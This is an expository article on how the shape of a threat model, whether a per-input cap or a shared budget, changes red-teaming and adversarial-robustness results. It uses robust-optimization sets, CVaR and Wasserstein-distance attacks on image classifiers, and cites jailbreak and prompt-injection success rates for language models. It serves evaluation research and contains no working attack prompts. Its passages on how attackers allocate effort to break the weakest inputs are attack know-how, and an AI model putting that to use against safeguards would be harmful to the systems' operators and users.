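# Choosing the shape of the threat model in red-teaming and robustness evaluations

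## What a threat model fixes, and what its shape is

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do in an evaluation of a system's safety or security. Two kinds of AI evaluation depend on one. A robustness evaluation measures how often a trained model, typically an image classifier, still answers correctly when someone alters its inputs to cause mistakes. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to learn whether an attacker could make it misbehave. Testers of a language model usually try to obtain harmful text or actions that the model should refuse, and an attack that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak.

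Red-teaming started mainly as a search for examples of bad behaviour, but it increasingly produces numbers that people use to compare systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises this shift. The usual number is the attack success rate, which *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers it reviewed. Developers also run such tests before a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers harmful requests, a search for critical jailbreaks, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. These results mean little to a reader who does not know what the testers let the attacker do. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that success rates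 measured under different threat models cannot be compared directly.

### The parts of a threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on classifiers along the same lines. Capabilities are worth splitting further into access (what the attacker can interact with) and effort (how much the attacker can do with that access), since an evaluator can vary one without changing the other.

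The attacker's goal determines what counts as success. Someone attacking an image classifier may want any wrong answer or a particular one. A malware author succeeds only when a detector classifies a malicious program as harmless. Success is harder to determine for language models because someone has to judge whether a response is harmful. Wan and colleagues had eight automated judges assess the same responses from two models under one attack. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge and the model, while a human annotator's labels gave rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models.

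The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the model and all its parameters, to black-box, where they know nothing of its inner workings. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, following an old rule in security that a defence should not rely on the secrecy of its design.

An attacker's access can mean control over the training data, the model itself, or the inputs it receives after training. It can also mean query access, the ability to send the system inputs and read its outputs. Robustness tests on images usually give the attacker control over the inputs, while red-teaming of a commercial language model usually gives query access.

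A threat model also fixes how much effort the attacker can use. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts both limits on the attacker's changes and computational effort as parts of the attacker's capability, and points out that an attacker without constraints can typically bypass any defence. Such an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and call the new label an error, so a test needs some limit to be informative. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which tests language-model agents over long conversations, defines an attack as successful only if it works within a maximum number of strategies and a maximum number of turns for each.

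### Size and shape

A threat model's limit on effort has a size and a shape. The size is how much total effort or change the threat model allows, and the shape is how the attacker may divide that total among inputs.

Suppose a burglar faces a building with ten locked doors. A per-input cap allows ten minutes at each door, and minutes left over at one door are lost. A shared budget of the same size allows a hundred minutes in total (or, equivalently, an average of ten per door), so the burglar may spend an hour on one lock and ignore the rest.

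Now suppose every lock takes twelve minutes to pick. The burglar opens no doors under the per-input cap, but opens eight under the shared budget, with four minutes left over. Two inspectors could therefore report "no doors opened" and "eight doors opened" for the same locks and the same total time, and both would be right.

Anyone who designs a safety evaluation has to choose the shape of its threat model and work out which of the evaluation's conclusions would change under a different shape.

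### What the evaluations count

An input is one item the system processes, such as a picture. A perturbation is the change the attacker makes to it. Measuring a perturbation requires a notion of distance, which for images is often the largest change to any one pixel. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attacker has made the most damaging perturbations the threat model allows. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a robust accuracy of 46% for its best classifier of small colour photographs when the attacker had full knowledge of the network, and more than 64% when the attacker had no direct access to it.

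In red-teaming, the counterpart of one picture is a request, which is one harmful goal in the test set. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, contains 510 requests. An attempt is one try at getting the target system to fulfil a request, and each response from the target counts as one attempt.

The name "attack success rate" is misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues observe, the metric usually gives the share of *goals* that the attacker achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. The two are equal if every request gets a single attempt, but otherwise they can differ widely, and papers do not always state how many attempts were made. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one published comparison that scored a new method on the best of 392 responses per request and the older method on one response. The reported rates were 89% and 31%, respectively.

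Writing the number of attempts into the measure removes this ambiguity. ASR@k is the share of requests that the target fulfils at least once within k attempts each:

$$\text{ASR@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1\le b\le k} G_{i,b}$$

where n is the number of requests and G is 1 if the b-th response to request i fulfils it, and 0 if not. The definition comes, with slightly different symbols, from He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*. Their title speaks of "shared" budgets, but they mean that every attack method gets the same allowance. Each request still has its own limit, so in the vocabulary used here it is a per-input cap.

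News coverage now quotes figures of this type. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives success rates after 15 attempts of 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Conversely, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) predicts how many attempts per request an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate, such as 90%.

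### A worst case over a set of allowed attacks

Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. An attacker who looks for the failure may find it directly. The goal of a robustness evaluation is therefore to find the worst result that any allowed attack could produce.

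To write this down, treat an attack on a whole test set as a list of perturbations, one for each of the n inputs. Let U be the set of lists that the threat model allows. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\min_{(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n)\in U}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i\right]$$

Here f is the classifier, the i-th input is x with correct label y, and δ is the perturbation. The bracket contributes 1 when the classifier is still right and 0 when it is wrong. The limit on the attacker sits entirely in U, which plays the part of what robust optimization, the mathematics of decisions that must withstand every case in a stated set, calls an uncertainty set. The two shapes from the burglar example become

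$$U_{\text{cap}}:\ \|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i \qquad\qquad U_{\text{shared}}:\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon$$

with ε setting the size. For red-teaming, replace the length of each perturbation by the number of attempts at each request.

Under a per-input cap, what the attacker uses on one input doesn't affect what remains for another, so an evaluator can split the problem into n small ones and solve them one at a time. Under a shared budget, the attacker has to decide where its effort will do the most damage. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) compares the two kinds of attacker. It measures the first by averaging the worst case on each input, and the second by finding the worst average over every shift of the data within a given distance.

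Mądry and colleagues built the first kind into the training of classifiers, with what people call the min-max formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. For each input x, the attacker picks the perturbation from the allowed set S that makes the loss largest. E is the average of those worst-case losses over all the data. The designer then picks the classifier's parameters, θ, to make that average as small as possible. Because the maximum is inside the average, the cap on perturbations applies to each input separately.

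Evaluators can rarely compute the worst case exactly, so they run the strongest attacks they have. An untried attack may succeed where those fail, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one.

Enlarging U gives the attacker new options and takes none away, so a given system's result can only worsen or stay the same. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, note this for robust accuracy, which equals ordinary accuracy at a budget of zero and falls as the budget grows. Red-teaming results can also worsen sharply. VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

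No such rule covers a comparison of two systems. Imagine a second building in which five locks take nine minutes each and the other five take an hour. With ten minutes per door, the burglar opens five doors here and none in the first building. With a hundred minutes to divide, a burglar who knows the locks still opens only five here, because the remaining fifty-five minutes are too few for a sixth, but opens eight in the first building. The safer building has become the less safe one. (Ten minutes at each door is one permitted way of dividing a hundred, so the shared budget is the larger set, and neither building could have come out better under it.)

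The minutes a lock takes correspond to an input's break distance, the size of the smallest change that makes a classifier get that input wrong. Carlini and colleagues list the average break distance as another common measure of robustness. The average alone would not have predicted the burglar's results, which depend on how the difficult and easy locks are spread.

A change in size can also change how attacks rank. He et al. compared attack methods on one Llama model and found that TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% at five attempts per request. At a hundred attempts, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Reporting results at several sizes would reveal such a reversal, but it would not reveal the effect of shape if the same per-request cap applied at every size.

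### How the per-input cap became the default

The habit goes back to work on images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reasoned that a format with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two pictures differently when every pixel differs by less than that. This limit is the same for every picture because it comes from the format. Their experiments also used larger limits that left the images readable to people. When each pixel in images of handwritten digits could change by up to a quarter of the range, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong.

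Mądry and colleagues then generalized the rule. They defined the allowed perturbations "for each data point" and chose them to capture whether two images look alike to a person. In 2023, Bai and colleagues wrote that most work on attacks had used pointwise limits like these. Carlini and colleagues had already conceded that this threat model was highly limited and a poor match for real threats. They defended it as precise enough to build on, and argued that a classifier that fails this test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones.

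Language-model testing followed the same pattern, but fixed the number of attempts per request instead of the change per image. HarmBench takes one response to each test case. He et al. allow up to 100 responses per request in their main comparison. *TRACE* (2026) lists the limits in several published protocols for multi-turn attacks. Most allow three conversations per request, and one allows six.

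The argument for capping the change to each image does not carry over so easily to a cap on attempts. Too large a change might turn an image into a picture of something else, so it made sense to limit the change to each image separately. A cap on attempts limits the attacker's work, and a twenty-first attempt does not change how harmful the request is. He and colleagues give a practical reason for counting responses, which is that providers impose quotas and rate limits and may suspend an account after repeated attacks. But those controls apply to the account as a whole, whatever mix of requests it sends.

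## The shapes robust optimization offers

In robust optimization, the uncertainty set contains the values that uncertain inputs to a decision, such as prices or demand, might take. Researchers have compared several shapes for this set, mostly without an attacker in mind, and worked out the drawbacks and guarantees of each.

### One decision for a whole set of cases

Suppose a lorry has a load limit of 11,000 kg. Each crate is labelled 100 kg, but its true weight can be up to 10 kg more or less. Going by the labels, the lorry can carry 110 crates. If the errors are as likely to go up as down, that load will be too heavy about half the time.

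The haulier's problem is an example of a linear constraint with uncertain coefficients:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i x_i\le b,\qquad a_i=\bar a_i+d_i\zeta_i,\qquad -1\le\zeta_i\le 1$$

Here x is the decision (how much of each item to load), a is the uncertain coefficient (the item's weight) and b is the limit. Each coefficient has an expected value ā and a largest possible deviation d, and ζ is the fraction of that deviation that actually occurs. A robust decision has to satisfy the constraint for every ζ in a chosen set Z:

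$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar a_i x_i+\max_{\zeta\in Z}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i x_i\zeta_i\le b$$

The second term is a safety margin, the extra room the haulier would have to leave if an adversary picked ζ from Z to make the load as heavy as possible.

This is a strict standard. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* (1999), defended it for "hard" constraints, where even a small violation is intolerable. Their examples include a bridge, where a small change in the forces can cause violent displacements, and a chemical plant, which can't use more of an intermediate product than the previous stage yielded. Their approach requires only a set of possible data, not a probability model.

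### Box, ellipsoid and budget

The simplest set is the box:

$$Z_{\text{box}}=\{\zeta:\ |\zeta_i|\le 1\ \text{for every } i\}$$

A box-shaped uncertainty set lets every coefficient reach its worst value at the same time. A hundred crates then need a margin of 1,000 kg, so the haulier can load exactly 100. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski called A. L. Soyster's early version of this approach "extremely conservative", because coefficients generally can't all be at their worst together.

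They preferred the ellipsoid, which limits the joint deviation:

$$Z_{\text{ell}}=\Big\{\zeta:\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\zeta_i^2\le\Omega^2\Big\}$$

Because the deviations are squared, doubling a deviation quadruples its share of the allowance, so concentrating deviation in a few coefficients uses up the allowance faster than spreading it evenly. Users often keep the box limits too, so that no single coefficient can leave its range. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski argued that ellipsoids take little data to describe and can approximate many more complicated sets. Ellipsoids also lead to optimization problems that modern solvers can handle at large scale.

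Bertsimas and Sim proposed the budget set in *The Price of Robustness* (2004):

$$Z_{\text{budget}}=\Big\{\zeta:\ |\zeta_i|\le 1\ \text{for every } i,\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{n}|\zeta_i|\le\Gamma\Big\}$$

The adversary can push at most Γ coefficients to their worst values, or spread the same total over more coefficients. If Γ is a whole number, the margin is the sum of the Γ largest values of d times x. Setting Γ to 0 ignores the uncertainty, and setting it to n restores the box. The robust problem stays linear, so ordinary linear-programming software can solve it.

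### How a smaller set can still protect

In *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014) say that a set provides a probabilistic guarantee at level ε only if any decision that satisfies the constraint for every case in the set also satisfies it with probability at least 1 − ε when the data are random.

The obvious way to get such a guarantee is to make the set big enough to contain a share 1 − ε of all outcomes. Hong, Huang and Lam (2017), in *Learning-based Robust Optimization*, build sets from data in this way, but they note that a set doesn't need to contain most outcomes to give the guarantee. The ellipsoid and the budget set are good examples. Suppose the deviations are independent, average zero and stay between −1 and 1. Then the chance of violating the constraint is at most

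$$e^{-\Omega^2/2}\ \text{ for the ellipsoid},\qquad e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}\ \text{ for the budget set}$$

Bertsimas and Sim assumed that the deviations are also symmetric, which makes the average zero automatically.

The ellipsoid bound holds because independent errors mostly cancel. Write z for d times x, and ‖z‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared z's. The ellipsoid's margin is then Ω‖z‖, and for any positive t,

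$$P\Big(\sum_i z_i\zeta_i>\Omega\|z\|\Big)\le e^{-t\Omega\|z\|}\prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tz_i\zeta_i}\big]\le e^{-t\Omega\|z\|+t^2\|z\|^2/2}$$

The first step uses Markov's inequality and relies on independence to turn the expectation into a product. The second uses a standard bound for variables that average zero and stay between −1 and 1. Choosing t = Ω/‖z‖ gives the result. Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet give the same bound for an ellipsoid cut off by the box, and note that the bound doesn't depend on the number of uncertain parameters.

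The budget bound follows from the ellipsoid bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if the squares of n deviations add up to at most Γ²/n, their absolute values add up to at most Γ. The budget set therefore contains the whole cut-off ellipsoid with Ω = Γ/√n, and a decision that withstands the budget set also withstands the ellipsoid. Substituting Γ/√n for Ω in the ellipsoid bound gives the budget bound.

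For n = 100 and a 1% target, the calculation is

$$\Gamma=\sqrt{2\cdot 100\cdot\ln 100}\approx 30.3$$

For a hundred identical crates, the box set covers the case where all 100 are at their worst-case weight, which requires a margin of 1,000 kg. The budget set requires about 303 kg, as does the ellipsoid with Ω of about 3.03.

The advantage over the box grows with the number of coefficients, n, because Γ grows only with the square root of n. With 10,000 coefficients, Γ is about 303, or 3% of them. With ten, Γ is 9.6, so there is almost no advantage.

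Now suppose that every crate is exactly 10 kg too heavy or 10 kg too light, with equal chances. Every possible outcome contains 100 full deviations and the budget set allows only about 30, so none of the possible outcomes are in the set. The guarantee still holds because the heavy and light crates offset each other, but the bound is quite loose. The true chance of exceeding the 303 kg margin is below 0.1%, and a margin of 240 kg would have been enough for the 1% target.

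All of this assumes that the errors are independent. If someone weighed all the crates on one faulty scale, the errors would all go in the same direction. Each error could still average zero and stay within 10 kg while the load was 1,000 kg over its labelled weight half the time. Of the three margins, only the box's would be large enough.

### The price of robustness

The price of robustness is how much worse the best decision becomes when it has to withstand the uncertainty set. The haulier could load 110 crates by trusting the labels, but only 100 under the box, which protects against every case. Accepting a 1% risk allows 106 crates (their margin is about 312 kg), which lowers the price of robustness from ten crates to four.

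In practice, robust solutions can give up very little optimality. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, studied 90 problems from NETLIB, a well-known collection of linear programs. They found that small errors in the data could make the usual solutions badly infeasible, while the robust solutions "nearly lose nothing in optimality".

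Two sets with the same guarantee can require different margins. Suppose that 30 of the hundred crates can be off by 10 kg and the other 70 by only 1 kg. The box then needs a margin of 370 kg, the budget set 300 kg and the ellipsoid 168 kg. The budget set needs much more than the ellipsoid because it lets the adversary use 30 of its 30.3 deviations on the 30 crates with the largest possible errors. The ellipsoid doesn't allow all 30 of those crates to be off by the full 10 kg at once.

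### Letting the adversary choose which cases count

Reweighting sets let the adversary change how much each value counts, but not the values themselves. Suppose an evaluator gives a language model 100 prompts and scores the harm in each response. Ninety responses score 0, nine score 20 and one scores 100. The ordinary average gives every prompt a weight of 1/100 and comes to 2.8. An adversary who can choose the weights will put more weight on the high scores, so the result depends on the limits on the weights.

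Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure widely used in finance, corresponds to a cap on each weight:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i s_i\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i=1,\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,n}$$

Here s is the score of an input and q is its weight. The adversary does best by giving the highest score as much weight as the cap allows, then the next highest, until the weight runs out. The result is the average over the worst 1 − α of the inputs. At the worst 10%, α is 0.9 and each input can count for up to ten times its usual weight. The adversary can therefore put all the weight on a tenth of the inputs and ignore the rest. Changing α works like a dial for concentration:

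| Share of prompts averaged | Largest weight, relative to normal | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1× | 2.8 |
| Worst 50% | 2× | 5.6 |
| Worst 10% | 10× | 28 |
| Worst 5% | 20× | 36 |
| Worst 1% | 100× | 100 |

*Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) expresses the same limit on a different scale, where a limit of ε gives CVaR at level ε/(1 + ε), so ε = 9 corresponds to the worst 10%. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that the worst-case result rises with ε, but never at an increasing rate. In the example, each extra multiple of the normal weight adds 2.8 to the score until the cap reaches ten times normal, and 0.8 after that.

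A cap on each weight isn't the only option. *Worst-case sensitivity* also covers the total variation set, which limits the sum of all the changes in weight. An adversary who can move 10% of the total weight would take it from the harmless prompts and put it all on the single worst one, for a score of 12.8. So the choice between a per-input cap and a shared budget comes up again for weights: CVaR limits each weight separately, while total variation limits how much weight moves in all. (Wasserstein sets, another family, let the adversary move the data themselves and limit the average distance.)

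Some evaluators of language models already use CVaR. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms, compares the safety of models mainly by their average risk over the worst 5% of prompts. It also reports how much the risk varies between prompts, because a model that is usually low-risk may still fail severely on a few.

CVaR and the budget set are more closely related than their formulas suggest. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) shows that a norm built from CVaR is the same as the norm used for the budget set, with

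$$\Gamma=n(1-\alpha)$$

The budget set's margin is the sum of the Γ largest terms, and CVaR is the average of those terms, so the margin is Γ times the CVaR. A budget of 30 out of 100 coefficients therefore allows the same concentration as CVaR at the worst 30%.

### Risk measures as uncertainty sets

CVaR is one of many risk measures, which are rules for turning an uncertain loss into a single number. Mathematicians call a risk measure coherent if it meets four conditions:

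- A loss that is at least as large in every case never gets a lower risk.
- Adding a fixed amount to the loss adds the same amount to the risk.
- Multiplying the loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- The risk of two losses together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR meets all four. Value at risk, the threshold where the worst cases begin, fails the last one. For example, if two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100, each loan alone has a value at risk of 0 at the 95% level. But the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, so the pair has a value at risk of 100.

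Every coherent risk measure can be written as a worst-case average over some set of weights. (This holds exactly when there are finitely many cases, as in a test set.) Bertsimas and Brown (2009), in *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Linear Optimization*, used this theory to turn a decision maker's attitude to risk into an uncertainty set. Suppose there are N past records of the coefficients, and let Q be the set of weights that belongs to the risk measure ρ. Then

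$$\rho(a^\top x)=\max_{q\in Q}\sum_{j=1}^{N}q_j\,(a^{j\top}x)=\max_{a\in U}a^\top x,\qquad U=\Big\{\sum_{j=1}^{N}q_j a^j:\ q\in Q\Big\}$$

where the j-th record is the vector a with the superscript j. Keeping the risk below b is therefore exactly the same as satisfying the constraint for every a in U.

Suppose the haulier has ten days of records and uses CVaR at the worst 20%. U then contains the average of every pair of days and all mixtures of those averages. If the haulier used the plain average instead, U would be a single point, and if it planned for the worst day, U would contain all mixtures of the ten records. Conversely, using any closed set of weights in this formula gives a coherent risk measure.

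An evaluator who reports a summary statistic instead of describing an attacker is still choosing a shape for the threat model. For example, averaging over the worst 5% of prompts gives the same number as assuming an adversary who can give any prompt up to twenty times its normal weight.

### From coefficients to test inputs

An evaluator can apply these sets to a safety evaluation by treating test inputs as the coefficients, and the perturbation of an image or the number of attempts at a request as the deviation. The constraint becomes a requirement that average error or harm stay below some limit. The system under test is the decision, and because it already exists, the evaluator only has to find the adversary's best move. Training a system to do well against that move, as Mądry and colleagues did with their min-max formula, is closer to the full problem of robust optimization.

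The box is an exact match because it is a per-input cap. Reweighting sets also match exactly once the evaluator has the scores, because an average is linear in its weights. The result then describes the worst allowed mix of those test inputs, but doesn't cover kinds of input that the test set left out.

The budget set resembles a shared budget, but it also limits each input. In the building with ten doors, a limit of twenty minutes at any one door and a hundred minutes overall is a budget set with Γ = 5. The burglar can spend twenty minutes at each of five doors, but can't spend an hour on one lock, which a pure shared budget would allow.

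It also matters whether the requirement applies to the average or to each input separately. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show that when a decision has to satisfy several constraints, each constraint only has to hold in its own worst case, even if the uncertainties in different constraints are linked. Suppose the building's owner insists that no door may open at all. A burglar with a hundred minutes to divide among the doors is then exactly as dangerous as one with a hundred minutes for every door, because a single open door breaks the rule. Whether the budget is shared matters only when the score adds up results across inputs, as robust accuracy and attack success rates do.

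The analogy fits damage less well. In a linear constraint, half the deviation does half the harm, but a classifier's answer doesn't change until the perturbation reaches the break distance. So the adversary under a linear constraint with a budget set chooses the coefficients that do the most damage when fully moved, while an attacker who wants to cause as many classifier errors as possible chooses the inputs with the smallest break distances.

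Some of the mathematical shortcuts stop working too. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski can add all mixtures of the allowed cases to an uncertainty set without changing the robust problem, but adding mixtures to a threat model can make the attacker stronger. For example, a burglar who may spend ten minutes at either of two doors, but can't visit both, can open only one if each has a five-minute lock. Mixing the two options in equal parts gives the burglar five minutes at each door, which is enough to open both.

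The probability bounds carry over least well because they apply to errors that arise independently and partly cancel. An attacker chooses perturbations that all push towards failure, like the errors from the faulty scale. The figure of 30 in 100 therefore doesn't justify limiting an attacker to 30 of 100 inputs. Any such limit would have to be based on facts about the attacker, such as their time or access.

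## A cap on each image or an average over all images

Several research groups have tested the same image classifiers with a cap on the change to each image and with a cap on the average change over all images. To compare the two, they describe both as limits on the Wasserstein distance between the original test set and the attacked one.

### Measuring how far a whole test set has moved

Picture each test image as a heap of sand, placed according to its pixel values so that similar images lie close together. An attack pushes some of the heaps to new places. The Wasserstein distance is the least effort it takes to turn the first arrangement into the second, where effort grows with the amount of sand and with how far it travels. Formally, if P is the original distribution of images and Q is the attacked one,

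$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

The transport plan π gives the amount of weight moved from each original point z to each new point z′, and "inf" selects the plan with the least total movement. The distance d between two images is infinite if their labels differ, so the attacker can change an image but not its correct label. The order p is at least 1 and sets how heavily long moves count.

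If the attacker changes image i by δ, keeping the Wasserstein distance within a radius ε comes down to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\delta_i\|^p\le\varepsilon^p\ \text{ for finite } p,\qquad\qquad \max_i\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for } p=\infty$$

Order 1 limits the average change over all images, so the images share one budget. Order 2 limits the average squared change, as an ellipsoidal uncertainty set does in robust optimization. Order infinity caps the change to each image at ε.

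As the order p rises from 1 to infinity, an attacker can move fewer images far beyond the radius. It can move at most a share 1/k^p of the images by k times the radius. For twice the radius, that limit is half of the images at order 1, a quarter at order 2, about one in a thousand at order 10, and none at order infinity.

(These formulas match each image with its own altered version. The true Wasserstein distance can be smaller, because an attacker who turned two pictures of cats into exact copies of each other would leave the test set as a whole unchanged. Bai and colleagues used the simpler matching in their experiments because finding the cheapest plan takes too much computation.)

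At equal radius, a shared budget is at least as strong as a per-input cap, because it allows every attack that the cap allows. Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2017), proved this for every order. A shared budget of order 1 is also at least as strong as one of order 2, because the average change cannot exceed the square root of the average squared change.

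How much stronger depends on how unequal the images are. Bai and colleagues worked out the answer for small radii. Let g be the sensitivity of an image, meaning how fast the classifier's loss rises per unit of change in the most damaging direction. The worst-case average loss then rises by about

$$\varepsilon\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\ \text{ under the cap},\qquad\qquad \varepsilon\cdot\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i^2}\ \text{ at order 2}$$

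The capped attacker moves every image by ε, while the attacker at order 2 moves each image in proportion to its sensitivity. They do equal damage only if all images are equally sensitive. If half the images have a sensitivity of 1 and the other half have a sensitivity of 3, the attacker at order 2 does 12% more damage with its shared budget.

### The exact attack on classification error

An attacker who wants as many errors as possible either moves each image exactly to its break distance or leaves it alone, and so only has to choose which images to break.

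Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, showed that at order 1 this decision is a fractional knapsack problem. In the textbook version, a thief fills a bag of limited capacity with goods that can be cut into pieces, and does best by taking the goods with the highest value per kilogram first. Here the capacity is the budget, the weight of an image is its break distance d, and every image has the same value:

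$$\text{worst-case error}=\max_{v}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i v_i\le\varepsilon,\quad 0\le v_i\le\frac{1}{n}$$

The variable v is the share of the test set that comes from image i and ends up on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. The solution takes four steps:

1. Find the break distance of every image, which is zero if the classifier already gets the image wrong.
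2. Sort the images from the smallest break distance to the largest.
3. Break them in that order, paying each one's break distance, until the total budget of nε can't cover the next image.
4. Spend what is left on a fraction of the next image.

No other plan causes more errors. If an attacker caused an error on an image that needs a larger perturbation and skipped an image that needs a smaller one, swapping the two would cause the same number of errors and leave part of the budget unused.

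The fraction in the last step describes an attacker who breaks the next image only some of the time, so that the average change stays within the budget. An attacker who has to choose whole images follows the same sequence but stops before the fractional step. In a large test set the difference is negligible. For orders p above 1, each image uses d to the power p of a total budget of n times ε to the power p, which leaves the sequence unchanged.

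This shortcut works only for counting errors. For a general loss, finding the worst distribution can require a much larger calculation. *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) puts the standard linear program at about n² variables for n data points, which is already prohibitive for a few thousand images.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright also connected the attack to conditional value at risk. At order 1, they proved that the worst-case error stays at or below a share ρ exactly when

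$$\rho\times\big(\text{average of the smallest share }\rho\text{ of break distances}\big)\ \ge\ \varepsilon$$

The bracket is CVaR applied to break distances, with small distances as the bad outcomes. Under a per-input cap, the result depends only on how many break distances are at or below ε, whereas under a shared budget it depends on how far below or above ε they are.

### Ten images and two models

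Suppose two models each classify ten unaltered images correctly. Model A has a break distance of 1.1 on every image. Model B has a break distance of 0.5 on five images and 3 on the other five.

With a per-input cap of 1, an attacker can't break any image for Model A, so its robust accuracy is 100%. Under the same cap, the attacker can break the five weak images for Model B, which lowers its robust accuracy to 50%.

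An average budget of 1 gives the attacker a total of 10. That is enough to make Model A misclassify 10/1.1 = 9.1 images, so its accuracy falls to about 9%. Model B's five weak images use up 2.5 in total. The remaining 7.5 is enough for another two and a half images at 3 each, so its accuracy falls to 25%. (With whole images only, the scores are 10% and 30%.) Model B is therefore safer under the shared budget, even though Model A is safer under the cap.

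Raising the order of the Wasserstein distance shows the change from one result to the other:

| Order, with radius 1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (limit on the average) | 9.1% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 37.9% | 49.6% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 50.0% |
| Infinity (per-input cap) | 100% | 50.0% |

Model B hardly changes after order 5, because breaking its strong images now uses too much of the attacker's budget and breaking its weak ones still uses little. Model A keeps improving and overtakes Model B at about order 7.

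The example also shows that a score under a cap doesn't measure how far break distances exceed the cap. If Model A's developers raised every break distance from 1.1 to 2, its score under the cap would stay at 100%, but its score under the average budget would rise from 9% to 50%. Ho-Nguyen and Wright proved more generally that when the shared budget is small enough, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error is the one that makes the fewest ordinary errors and, among classifiers tied on that count, has the largest break distance on its weakest correctly classified image. By contrast, a small cap gives a perfect score to any classifier that makes no ordinary errors and clears the cap by any margin.

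On the other hand, only the cap shows that Model A withstands every change of size 1 and that Model B doesn't. Someone who knows that no attacker can make larger changes would be right to choose Model A.

### The first tests on real networks

Exact break distances are hard to compute for a neural network, so evaluators have to search for damaging changes. In 2023, Bai and colleagues designed what they believed was the first attack to use a shared budget. Earlier researchers had used Wasserstein distances to motivate their training methods but tested the networks with ordinary capped attacks.

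They ran the new attack on networks from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers trained to resist capped attacks. They used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They set the order at 2 and compared the results with those of AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of capped attacks, at the same radius. They measured the size of a change both by the largest change to any one pixel value and by the Euclidean length of all the changes together.

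The attack follows the classifier's loss uphill in 50 small steps and gives more of the budget to images where the loss is more sensitive. The choice of loss turned out to matter a great deal:

| Mean robust accuracy | Per-input cap (AutoAttack) | Order 2, cross-entropy | Order 2, DLR | Order 2, ReDLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change, radius 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
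| Euclidean length, radius 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

Capped attacks normally use cross-entropy or DLR ("difference of logits ratio") as the loss. With these losses, attacks with a shared budget appeared to do less damage than capped attacks in three of the four cases. The strongest possible attack with a shared budget can't do less damage than the strongest capped attack, so the attacks tested must have been using their budget inefficiently.

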